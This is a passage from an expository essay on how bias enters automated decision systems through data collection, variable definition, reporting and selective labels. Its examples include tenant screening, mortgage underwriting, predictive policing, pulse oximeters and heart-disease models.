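# How Bias Enters Automated Decisions Through Data Collection, Variable Definition and Policy

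## The steps between social conditions and an automated decision

Banks, hospitals, courts, landlords and welfare offices use automated procedures to decide whom to lend to, treat, release, house or investigate. Some of these procedures are short written rules, and others are statistical models fitted to past cases. Both depend on records made by institutions that have often treated some groups worse than others. Such treatment can be structural discrimination, which is unequal treatment that comes from the normal working of laws, institutions and past decisions, whether or not anyone now intends it. A procedure can carry the old inequality into new decisions whether it learns from these records or only applies a rule to them.

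Anyone choosing a remedy for a biased system has to know where the bias came in. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that the usual explanation, "biased data", covers too many different faults to help anyone repair one. They imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's because its data included too few women. She adds pictures of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector improves. A colleague tries the same remedy on a model that rates women as less suitable for jobs, but adding many more women to the data changes nothing. His model had learned from ratings that people gave to candidates, and more ratings from the same source have the same slant.

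### From a late rent payment to a refused application

An invented example, a firm that screens tenants for landlords, has all the steps in it.

1. *A social condition.* In one part of a city many people live on hourly wages that arrive irregularly. Elsewhere most people draw a monthly salary.
2. *An event.* A tenant's wages come late, and she pays her rent nine days late.
3. *A record.* Her letting company's software logs a late payment. A private landlord across the street shrugs off the same delay and writes nothing down.
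4. *A variable.* The screening firm turns such logs into a number, late payments in the past two years. Someone at the firm has to decide that nine days counts as late and two days does not.
5. *A finding or a trained model.* The firm compares past tenants and finds that landlords more often took those with many late payments to court for eviction. It builds a model that gives each applicant a risk score from 0 to 100.
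6. *A rule.* The firm advises landlords to refuse anyone who scores 70 or more.
7. *An action.* The tenant applies for a flat, scores 74 and gets a refusal.
8. *A new record.* She takes a weekly let from a company that logs every delay, and her file grows. The next version of the model learns from it.

Most of these steps involved a choice, usually made by a different person each time. The firm's statistician can do faultless work at step five without ever learning that the private landlord kept no log. The last step also leads back towards the first, because a refusal changes where the tenant lives and who keeps records on her. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which decisions shape the records used to make later decisions.

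The landlord wants to know whether this person will pay reliably. That is the construct, the thing one wants to know about a person but cannot read directly from a record. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for a construct or for membership of a group. The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, here an eviction case. It is only a proxy, because it depends on the landlord's readiness to sue as well as on the tenant's conduct. The count of late payments is an input variable, which is information that the model or rule uses to reach its result. The model's output is the score, and 70 is the threshold, the score at which a different action begins.

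Labels are easily mistaken for what they are meant to measure, which is a reason to question them. Suresh and Guttag give the examples of arrests as a proxy for crime and prescribed pain medication as a proxy for a patient's pain. Health programmes have similarly used spending on a patient as a proxy for medical need.

### Fixed rules and trained models

People write a fixed eligibility rule in advance, such as refusing anyone with more than three late payments, while a trained model gets its weights from past cases whose labels are known. *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) describes how American mortgage lending used both approaches in the 1990s. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, each introduced software for underwriting, which means judging whether a loan is an acceptable risk.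 Fannie Mae's early system applied the company's existing manual guidelines. Freddie Mac's system, Loan Prospector, applied new rules based on statistical analysis of loan performance. A third system, from the lender Countrywide, used rules based on observations of expert underwriters at work.

Manual guidelines typically limited a household's debt payments to less than 36 percent of its income, with some discretion. Loan Prospector reportedly accepted ratios as high as 72 percent, at first for borrowers with offsetting strengths such as good credit or a large down payment. A statistical model can weigh one risk against another in ways that are awkward to write into a manual. But Freddie Mac, which had published its manual rules, kept the new formula secret.

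The boundary between a model and a rule is less sharp than the names suggest, because a model becomes a rule as soon as someone attaches a threshold to it. For most applications, Loan Prospector returned only "accept" or "caution", and a human underwriter took over those marked "caution". A procedure can also pick up bias without machine learning, since software that copies expert underwriters will copy any prejudices they have.

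### Two meanings of bias

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two things people may mean when they call a set of records biased. The records may differ systematically from the observable world, or they may match it while that world differs from the one that would exist if society had eliminated illegitimate discrimination.

Accurate records can reflect unjust conditions such as housing segregation. *Structural racism in precision medicine* (Geneviève, Martani and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at the University of Chicago hospital system considered a machine-learning model for allocating hospital resources. They found that using postcodes in the model would have diverted resources from Black people to wealthy white people. Nothing in the case suggests that any postcode was wrong. Because housing was segregated, a correct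 postcode carried information about race and wealth.

Unequal reporting distorts records. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 burglaries a year, but residents report 80 in the first and only 40 in the second, perhaps because residents of the second trust the police less. Police files will show twice as much burglary in the first neighbourhood, and a model trained on them will learn a difference that does not exist. Unequal monitoring has the same effect. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, a factory that monitors one group of workers more strictly will observe more errors in that group, which can then seem to justify still more monitoring.

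The remedy for misdescription is better measurement, such as a survey that asks residents about burglaries directly, equal inspection of all workers, or a different label. Collecting more of the same records will not help, as Suresh and Guttag show with some notation. *X* is people's true characteristics and *Y* is their true outcomes. A sampling function *s* selects the people who enter the data, and the functions *r* and *t* turn *X* and *Y* into the recorded versions *X̂* and *Ŷ*. The goal is to learn the relation between *X* and *Y*, but the model learns the relation between *X̂* and *Ŷ*. Collecting more data changes *s*. If the distortion is in *r* or *t*, each additional person's data is distorted in the same way, as happened to the colleague with the hiring model.

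Better measurement would not solve the problem with the Chicago postcodes, because making every address accurate would not change segregation. The hospital can leave the variable out or allocate its resources by another criterion, and a government can act on housing itself. These are decisions about what the procedure ought to do, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about them. Suresh and Guttag give the example of image search. In 2018, women were 5 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives, so a page of results for "CEO" with 5 percent women would have been accurate. Google changed its results to show a higher share. Someone who dislikes that choice disagrees with Google's values, whereas a good survey could settle a disagreement about the burglary figures.

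An analyst cannot tell from the records alone which problem is present. A file with 80 burglaries in one place and 40 in another looks the same whether the reporting differed or the burglary did, so the analyst needs an outside source. A dataset can also have both problems. Arrests misstate crime where police patrol some communities more heavily, but Suresh and Guttag point out that even perfectly measured crime might reflect the historical factors that led to more of it in poorer neighbourhoods. Correcting the arrest figures for patrols would not remove the effect of those factors.

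### Earlier maps of the path

Suresh and Guttag divide the sources of harm in machine learning into six, roughly in the order developers meet them. Historical bias is an unwanted state of the world that the data may record accurately. Representation bias comes from having too few examples of some people, as with the smile detector. Measurement bias comes from inputs and labels that are poor proxies, especially ones that work differently for different groups. Aggregation bias arises when developers fit one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. For example, levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, seem to differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes.

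The remaining two come later. Evaluation bias occurs when the test data do not resemble the people the system will be used on. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4 and 4.4 percent of the images in two common collections for testing face analysis, so a commercial system could fail on them and still score well. Deployment bias occurs when people use a system for something other than its purpose, as when a court bases the length of a sentence partly on a score meant to predict future crime.

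This list is good but has gaps. It covers only machine learning, so it leaves out eligibility rules that officials write by hand and the whole process by which a research finding becomes a policy. Suresh and Guttag mention the choice of threshold when they describe how developers build a model, but they don't link any source of harm to it. Feedback loops appear in their diagram and in passing remarks but don't have their own category.

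Geneviève and colleagues start from the institutions instead. Their subject is precision medicine, which fits prevention and treatment to a person's genes, environment and way of life, and their concern is structural racism, the racial form of structural discrimination. They see it entering at three points. The first is the collection of health data, where minority patients are scarce and where doctors' unconscious bias affects what goes into the file. The next is the integration of those data into research and clinical tools. The Framingham risk score, a formula for predicting heart disease that researchers developed on mainly white Americans, overestimated risk in Hispanic and Japanese American men. (It did so in Germany and China as well, so race is only part of that story.)

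Their last point is about what the research delivers, including which problems anyone works on at all. A list of faults in models will miss this. Sickle-cell disease, which mainly affects people of colour, is about as severe as cystic fibrosis, which mainly affects white people, and has more patients in the United States. Yet between 2014 and 2018 American regulators approved two personalised drugs for cystic fibrosis and none for sickle-cell disease.

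The scheme covers only health care. Geneviève and colleagues present it in a debate paper, where they argue from examples and do not measure how much each point contributes. The scheme also has no separate category for defining variables or setting thresholds. One of their cases is an algorithm that gave Black patients less chance of extra care because it used health costs as its label. They blame the choice of label rather than the training data as such, but they have to file the case under the integration of biased data.

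### The case for statistical rules

An institution would not necessarily do better without statistics, because the people a model replaces have biases too and may be worse at the task. In 2002 Gates, Perry and Zorn published a test of Loan Prospector against human underwriters, and Gates, Waldron and Zorn reproduced its main results in *Automated Underwriting* (2003). The test used nearly 1,000 loans from 1993 and 1994 that Freddie Mac had bought under an affordable-housing initiative. Humans had assessed every loan at the time. The researchers ran the same loans through an emulation of the software and looked at which borrowers later fell 90 days behind.

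On loans where the human and the software disagreed, the software was clearly better at predicting which borrowers would fall behind. When the 1995 version accepted a loan and the human had urged caution, borrowers fell behind at about a fifth of the average rate, no more often than borrowers whom both had accepted. When the human had accepted a loan and the software flagged it for caution, the rate was 1.75 times the average. The published shares add up to an acceptance rate of about 45 percent for the 1995 version and about 52 percent for the humans. The 2000 version accepted 87 percent and still sorted the risks better than the humans had. Gates and colleagues also report that acceptances rose with each improvement in the software, particularly for minority families.

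The researchers who tested the system worked for Freddie Mac, which owned it, and their test contains only loans that a lender had made. Their result is still a serious one, but it doesn't address the problem that an accurate system can be unjust. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, find that automated systems with no information on race approve minority applicants less often, and that these applicants tend to have lower credit scores and higher leverage. Observable risk factors like these explain most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remains, and unobserved risk factors explain at least part of it. On these figures, removing lenders' prejudice would close little of the overall gap.

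Geneviève and colleagues argue that racial bias may affect a doctor's decisions only intermittently, while a biased algorithm repeats its error every time someone uses it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How does structural racism impact on data and AI?* (2021) objects to a British government commission's remark that an automated system may be imperfect but a human one may be worse. One of its objections is that automation adds jargon, which makes decisions harder for lay people to challenge.

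The mortgage result comes from one kind of model, built from the repayment of past loans. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang tested another kind, large language models, which learn from text. They gave the models real loan applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. According to Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, the models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates than otherwise identical white applicants, though the researchers also found that the disparities can be eliminated.

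Loan Prospector's wider lending also affected house prices. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that prices had risen by an extra 3.9 percent by 2000 in areas where Loan Prospector's early users had a market share 4.4 percentage points higher. Borrowers could get larger loans, but they used part of the extra money to pay more for the same houses.

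## Deciding who and what is recorded

In the tenant example, the private landlord wrote nothing down, so late payments in that building could never reach a model. For an event to become a stored record, someone from an institution must come across it or a member of the public must report it. An instrument or an official must then record it correctly, and somebody must keep the entry in a form that others can find and use.

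Small differences between groups compound across several filters. Suppose 100 identical events happen in each of two groups and must pass four filters to be recorded. If 90 percent pass each filter in one group and 80 percent in the other, the files will contain about 66 events from the first group and 41 from the second. Events can also be over-recorded, as in the factory that monitored one group of workers more strictly.

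### Contact with an institution

Many police records exist only because an officer was there. The buyer and seller in a drug deal have no reason to report it, and few people report a speeding car. Records of these offences therefore depend on where officers go and whom they stop. Predictive policing software learns from police records. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* divides this software into systems that forecast where crime will happen and systems that forecast who will be involved.

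Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, identified 13 American jurisdictions that used or developed predictive policing software during periods of corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. They judged the policing by the findings of government investigations and court-monitored settlements. In nine of the 13, police records from the unlawful period were available to train or inform the software. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive.

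The American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois found that a significant number of Chicago's street stops from 2012 to 2014 were unlawful and that they disproportionately affected Black residents. From 2012, the Chicago police also used versions of the Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of becoming a victim or an offender in a shooting or homicide. Most of its input variables came from arrest records, and 56 percent of the city's Black men under 30 had a score.

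For most of the other places, the review shows only that bad records and new software existed at the same time. Richardson and colleagues also chose places with documented misconduct, so the figure of nine out of 13 doesn't show how common the problem is across the country. An investigation can establish that officers made unlawful stops without showing how many similar people they left alone. To measure that, researchers need a count of the offence from a source other than the police.

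Beckett and colleagues used survey data and ethnographic observation to estimate the racial make-up of people delivering drugs in Seattle, then compared it with arrests. According to *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023), Beckett and colleagues found that the geographic concentration of police resources led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. The estimate is imperfect because survey respondents may not be candid and observers cannot easily watch a sale in a private flat.

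Uneven policing also changes what an arrest record means. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that a person in a heavily policed area needs fewer offences to reach a given number of arrests. If two people have three arrests each but only one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably offended less, assuming that where they live has little effect on how they behave. A model that uses only their arrests will score them the same.

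Phones can measure speeding, which gives a better benchmark for police stops. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) uses records from a company that tracks driving, covering about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers in ten American cities. For each police beat, or patrol area, the company calculated the share of driving time spent at least 15 kilometres an hour over the limit. The study compares these shares with nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding.

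The amount of speeding had almost nothing to do with who lived in a beat: its correlation with the share of non-white residents was 0.04. Enforcement was less even. After adjustment for driving behaviour, a beat with 75 percent non-white residents had on average about 20 percent more speeding stops than a beat with 75 percent white residents. But the average hides opposite patterns. For the same pair of beats, the estimate for Mesa, Arizona, implies nearly three times as many stops in the non-white one, and the estimate for Houston implies little more than half as many. (The Houston result is fragile. It vanished when the researchers tried a different statistical model.)

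Cai and colleagues attribute the variation partly to how tightly police concentrate their efforts. In each city, areas with a tenth of the population accounted for 56 to 76 percent of speeding stops. In a segregated city, where police park a few patrol cars can largely determine which group appears most often in the records, even if nobody intends that result.

The phone data did not include drivers' race, so the study compared neighbourhoods rather than people, although the racial mix of stopped drivers closely matched that of local residents. The tracked drivers may also be more careful than most. A second source, from the navigation company TomTom, gave broadly similar results. The study also found that traffic stops overall, including those for faults such as broken taillights, were more frequent in non-white areas in all ten cities. Phone data does not record such faults, so the study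 could not tell how much of this difference came from enforcement and how much from drivers' conduct.

In health care, unequal contact usually leaves people out of the data. *Precision Public Health and Structural Racism in the United States* (Geneviève, Martani and colleagues, 2022) describes how COVID-19 testing centres stood mainly in wealthy, white neighbourhoods. Early billing data also suggested that African Americans were less likely to be offered a test than white patients with similar symptoms. Counts of positive tests therefore missed infections in poorer areas, and officials who used average counts to decide when to close schools were relying on skewed figures. Antibodies stay in the blood after an infection, so they can reveal cases that testing missed. A nationwide study of dialysis patients found antibodies two to three times as often in patients from Hispanic and Black neighbourhoods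 as in patients from white ones.

Some people avoid contact with institutions because they fear the consequences. Chen, Pierson and colleagues note in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2021) that autism diagnoses among Hispanic children in California fell after federal policies required hospitals to verify citizenship. A planner who looked only at diagnoses might have concluded that fewer of these children needed help.

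### How records of stops can hide discrimination

Researchers have often studied racial bias in policing from police records alone, comparing how officers treated the Black and white people they stopped. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue that this method fails if officers also discriminated in choosing whom to stop, because the records leave out people whom officers saw but did not stop.

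Suppose officers observe 100 white people and 100 Black people, and in each group 20 are doing something serious and 80 something trivial. The officers stop everyone doing something serious. They also stop half of the Black people doing something trivial, but none of the white people doing the same. In total, they stop 20 white people and 60 Black people.

Officers then handcuff 50 percent of the white people and 60 percent of the Black people they stopped for serious conduct, and 10 percent of the Black people they stopped over something trivial. The files now show 10 handcuffings in 20 stops of white people, or 50 percent, and 16 in 60 stops of Black people, or 27 percent. Officers discriminated in both stopping and handcuffing, yet an analyst with only these files would conclude that they treated Black people more leniently.

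Researchers cannot easily compare like with like by adjusting for how serious the conduct was, because the only account of the conduct is usually the officer's, and a form leaves out much of what made the officer act. Knox and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot use the files to answer many of their questions, even questions about the people whom officers did stop. They reworked published findings and showed that the usual estimate can severely understate discrimination or hide it entirely. They propose a correction, as well as bounds, which are the lowest and highest levels of discrimination that fit the records. The same difficulty arises wherever an outcome is known only for people whom an earlier decision selected.

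This problem disappears if officers choose whom to stop without regard to race. Researchers can test that condition with data on drivers whom nobody stopped. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used more than 19 million location readings to track 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. At the same speed, minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to get a speeding ticket. Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) reports that the researchers found no discernible difference in how the groups drove. The gap is small in absolute terms, at most about one extra ticket in 28 years of full-time driving, largely because Lyft drivers seldom speed by much.

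### Reports from the public

Some makers of predictive policing software respond to these criticisms by leaving out arrests. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, has said that it uses victims' reports and excludes arrests and drug offences. This response has some merit. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh, relies on offences whose reporting is less dependent on police presence than that of other crimes.

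Such files still depend on whether victims call the police. In 2018, according to the national victim survey, Americans reported 63 percent of robberies to the police but only 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reviews evidence that older victims and women report crimes more often. In one American study, Black victims of assaults by Black offenders had the highest reporting rate, 44 percent, against 25 to 33 percent for other racial pairings of victim and offender. Missing reports therefore cannot be assumed to come from poor or minority areas, and have to be measured in each city.

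Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents across 19 districts, asking whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the district of Usaquén had the highest share of victims, 18 percent, and the lowest reporting rate, 13 percent. In the district of Kennedy, 13 percent were victims and 28 percent of them reported it. Police would therefore hear from about 23 victims per 1,000 residents in Usaquén and 36 in Kennedy, even though crime victims were more common in Usaquén.

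Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey's victim rates. They then deleted crimes at random until the remainder matched each district's reporting rate, and fitted a model similar to PredPol's to both versions. Models of this type come from the study of earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected rate of crime at place (*x*, *y*) and time *t* is

λ(*x*, *y*, *t*) = μ(*x*, *y*) + Σ *g*(*t* − *tₖ*, *x* − *xₖ*, *y* − *yₖ*)

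Here μ is a steady background rate, and each past crime *k* adds a temporary rise, *g*, which fades with time and distance. An unreported crime therefore lowers the predicted rate in two ways, because it reduces the estimated background rate and its own term is missing from the sum.

Each day the model chose 50 squares, each one kilometre across, as hot spots for patrols, using data that included no arrests. It gave every district roughly the right number of hot spots when trained on all crimes, but when trained only on reported crimes, it gave Usaquén 20 percent of the hot spots it should have had and Kennedy 126 percent. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 percent of victims reported the crime to the police, a square needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model would choose it.

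Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the adjusted forecasts often placed them in the wrong squares. Suppose two squares have ten crimes each and a fifth of victims report. By chance, police may hear of three crimes in one square and one in the other. Dividing by 0.2 turns these counts into 15 and 5, which widens a chance gap of two crimes to ten. A full correction would need a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas.

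These results come from a simulation with artificial crimes, so the exact percentages apply only to that set-up. The distortion does not seem to depend on the earthquake model, since a simple moving average of past crimes produced much the same errors. Researchers still do not always allow for it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses records from Baltimore, applies the same reporting probability to every neighbourhood. The study also treats the database as a complete list of crimes, which it acknowledges is untrue.

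### The measuring instrument

Even patients who receive prompt hospital care can have inaccurate measurements in their records. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through a finger. Skin pigment also absorbs some of that light, so a device calibrated mostly on light-skinned people can overestimate blood oxygen in people with dark skin.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared hospital patients' oximeter readings with the standard for accuracy, a direct laboratory measurement of oxygen in arterial blood. In its University of Michigan data, when the oximeter gave an apparently acceptable reading of 92 to 96 percent, the true level was below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of readings for Black patients and 3.6 percent for white patients. The study used patients' race and did not measure skin colour, so it can only approximate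 the effect of pigment. Still, a rule that sends help when the recorded value drops below 92 would have missed these low levels, about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

For years, regulators asked for little evidence that pulse oximeters work well on dark skin. In 2013, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration recommended testing them on at least ten healthy people, of whom at least two, or 15 percent if that was more, should have dark skin. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance that called for 150 or more participants and a wider range of skin tones. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers. Better devices also cannot correct the readings that hospitals have already stored, and developers will continue to train models on that data.

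Automatic instruments sometimes reduce racial disparities in who is recorded. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) found that tickets from automatic speed cameras matched the racial make-up of the people on the road better than police stops did. A camera's speed reading doesn't depend on who is driving, but cameras record only on the roads where a city has installed them. When officers write down the speed themselves, they have discretion over what is recorded. Goncalves and Mello (2021) found that Florida Highway Patrol officers favoured white drivers by putting lower speeds on their tickets.

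### What institutions keep, code and link

Police do not record every crime that victims report. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) separates the public's decision to report a crime from the police's decision to record it, and gives an example from Kensington. Middle-class residents tended to report crimes, and police tended to accept their complaints. Police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. Crimes against the last two groups therefore go unrecorded for different reasons, and a campaign to encourage reporting would do little for people whom the police turn away.

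Targets can distort police records. Richardson and colleagues recount how some New York commanders, under pressure to show falling crime, went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. Some officers there also planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas, which put false entries in the records. In Los Angeles, police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The force was already working with PredPol when this came to light in 2015, but there is no evidence on whether the software used those records. In Chicago, officers kept no record of frisks, so nobody could count them.

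Clinics assign the diagnosis codes in health records mainly to get paid. Chen and colleagues note that facilities have incentives to over-report some conditions and under-report others, and that overlapping codes create ambiguity. A patient with a diabetes code probably has diabetes, but a patient without one may be healthy or may never have been tested. Software that treats every missing code as a "no" will therefore count people without access to care as healthy.

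Some patients are more likely than others to have gaps in their records. In the United States, uninsured Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than privately insured white patients to have a primary care doctor who uses electronic records. Even a complete record partly reflects how the health system behaves. Chen and colleagues cite a large study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process predicted three-year survival better than the patient's physiological measurements did. Doctors often order a test because they are already worried about the patient, and the order itself goes into the record.

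Privacy rules remove other entries after collection. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention withholds the figure when a county has fewer than ten deaths from a given disease. The rule keeps families from being identified, but it also hides deaths in small populations and from rare causes. Chen and colleagues give the example of maternal deaths, where such gaps have held back research into what raises the rate.

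Data on race or ethnicity matter most for finding any of these gaps, but they are often poor or absent. Canada and France do not record race in their national health databases. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) reports that race in American police records may be given by the person, taken from state files or judged by an official on sight, and that one person's race can change between records in a single jurisdiction. Linking such records may therefore place the same person in two groups. *What's Missing from Data Modernization?* (Porter, Castrucci and Orr, 2023) points out that state and federal agencies often define and hold the data of Indigenous peoples, who then struggle to get access to records that misrepresent them.

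### Checking a dataset

Before using a dataset, an analyst can note for each field which institution made the entry, what triggered it, who could not have triggered it, and which independent source it could be compared with. The answers for some of the fields above would look like this.

| Field | Institution | What triggered the entry | Who could not trigger it | Independent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
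| Arrest for drug delivery | Police | An officer saw or suspected a sale | People dealing where officers seldom go | Surveys and street observation |
| Speeding ticket | Police | An officer stopped a driver | Speeders on roads without patrols | Speeds from phones |
| Reported burglary | Police | A victim called and police accepted the report | Victims who stayed silent or whom police turned away | A survey of victims |
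| Low oxygen reading | Hospital | The oximeter showed a value below the limit | Patients whose device read too high | An arterial blood sample |
| Diagnosis code | Clinic | A clinician saw and billed for a patient | People who could not get care | Examinations of a random sample of residents |

Filling in the column on who could not trigger an entry takes some imagination, because these people are not in the file. It helps to ask someone who creates the entries, such as a desk sergeant or a billing clerk, what they leave out on an ordinary day.

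The independent source is useful only if it doesn't share the weakness it is meant to reveal. Hospital admissions are a poor check on a clinic's diagnosis codes if the same people avoid both the hospital and the clinic. The source also has to be as detailed as the decision requires. The American victim survey covers around 95,000 households, but its published reporting rates are either national or divided only into urban, suburban and rural areas, so they are of little use to a city choosing which streets to patrol. Bogotá's survey has much finer geographic detail, but even that could not correct forecasts for individual grid squares.

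Often no independent source exists. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a partial substitute that needs only the crime records. The method finds areas with similar records and checks whether one area's reporting profile differs from the others. According to the paper, a difference is not an estimate of missing crime and does not establish a cause. An auditor can use the results to decide where to send a survey team first. But if people in all the similar areas avoid the police to the same degree, none of those areas will stand out.

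## Handling outcomes known only for people already selected

A bank that turns down a loan applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid, so its file on her has no outcome label, even if the rest is accurate. Researchers call labels selective when an institution learns the outcome only for people chosen by an earlier decision. The test of Loan Prospector had this gap because it covered only loans that a lender had made.

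*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) explains the problem for machine learning using the example of bail. A court sees whether a defendant returns for his hearing only if a judge released him. A county that runs a child abuse hotline learns what was happening in a home only if a call worker sends someone to investigate. A hospital has biopsy results only for patients whom a doctor referred. Data from tax audits have the same gap, as do the past investigations that Amsterdam used to build a model for checking welfare applications.

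People whose outcomes are known usually differ from people whose outcomes are not, because someone deliberately chose between them. Suppose a bank is predicting loan defaults, where *X* is the information in an applicant's file, *Y* = 1 means that the applicant defaults, and *D* = 1 means that the bank approved the loan and could therefore see the outcome. The bank wants P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of default among all applicants with a given file. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on past outcomes instead estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance among applicants the bank approved. Testing the model on more past cases will not reveal the difference, because, as D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the test data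 come from the same decision system that people hope to improve.

This problem has an older name in medicine, verification bias. Doctors often give a definitive test such as a biopsy only to people who test positive on a cheaper screening test. A study that counts only people who had both tests leaves out most of the cancers that screening missed, so it overstates the share of people with cancer whom screening detects. It also leaves out most of the healthy people who screened negative, so it overstates the false positive rate. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983.

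### How unchecked cases change the answer

Suppose an office pays benefits to 10,000 people in each of two groups, and 1,000 claims in each group contain an error. In group A, officials check a claim only on strong suspicion, and they find 200 errors in the 500 claims they check. In group B, they check on weaker suspicion and find 225 errors in 1,500 claims.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
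| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims checked | 500 | 1,500 |
| Errors found | 200 | 225 |
| Error rate if unchecked claims count as correct | 2.0% | 2.25% |
| Error rate among checked claims only | 40% | 15% |
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |

An analyst who counts unchecked claims as correct will conclude that group B makes slightly more errors, while one who drops them from the same file will conclude that group A makes nearly three times as many. The arithmetic is right in both cases. The treatment of unchecked cases can therefore reverse the apparent direction of bias, and models built on the two sets of figures could send investigators towards different groups.

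The file is not enough to settle the matter, because it does not include the 800 errors in group A and the 775 in group B that nobody found. Without further assumptions, we can conclude from it only that group A's error rate is between 2 percent, if every unchecked claim is correct, and 97 percent, if every one is wrong.

Hospital data often count untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, point out that several definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, depend on a blood culture, so a patient who never had one counts as free of sepsis. They also note that doctors test women too rarely for heart disease. A model trained on data that count untested women as healthy may recommend even fewer tests for women.

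### Why reweighting often fails

The usual way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. If officials checked one in ten claims from self-employed people, each checked claim counts as ten. In general, the weight is 1 / P(*D* = 1 | *X*). Begg and Greenes's correction similarly takes the share of ill people among verified patients with a certain screening result and applies it to unverified patients with the same result.

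Reweighting works only if the earlier decision used nothing relevant beyond what is in the file. Suppose 100 claims look identical on paper. An official checks ten of them because the claimants sounded evasive on the telephone, and finds five errors. Reweighting counts each of these ten claims ten times, which gives an estimate of 50 errors. If the other 90 claims contain nine errors, the true figure is 14. No choice of weights based on the file will help, because the file doesn't include the telephone calls. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the similar case of a judge or care worker who acts on an impression of someone's demeanour.

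Reweighting also requires that every kind of case had some chance of selection. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that in New Hampshire a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges release none of these defendants, the weight, which is one divided by the chance of release, is undefined, and a model can only guess about them from other kinds of defendant. Skilled experts create the same gaps, since a doctor who can confidently rule out a disease never orders the test. A tiny chance of selection is little better than none, because the few cases selected then get very large weights.

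A prostate cancer study by Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, shows how little evidence a correction may have to rely on. The study had complete results on three screening tests for 403 men, of whom 166 had a biopsy. Of the 237 who did not, 220 had tested negative on all three tests. Only one man with three negative results had a biopsy, because software had flagged something on his scan. Begg and Greenes's formula would assign his biopsy result to all 220.

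### Heart attacks and the electrocardiogram

Selective labels can make a model worse than useless for people who were never tested. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examined models that predict acute coronary syndrome from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The syndrome is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart and includes heart attacks and unstable angina. Doctors can fully confirm it only by catheterisation, threading a thin tube into the heart's arteries, so they confirm it only in patients they already suspect of having it.

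The researchers used records from an American emergency department, where 2,437 visits led to catheterisation within ten days and 65,854 led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They trained three models on the catheterised patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

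Among catheterised patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770. Untested patients have no catheter result, so the researchers looked at who had a serious heart event, such as a heart attack, or died within 30 days. For these patients, the same models scored 0.381 to 0.478, which means they tended to give higher scores to patients in less danger.

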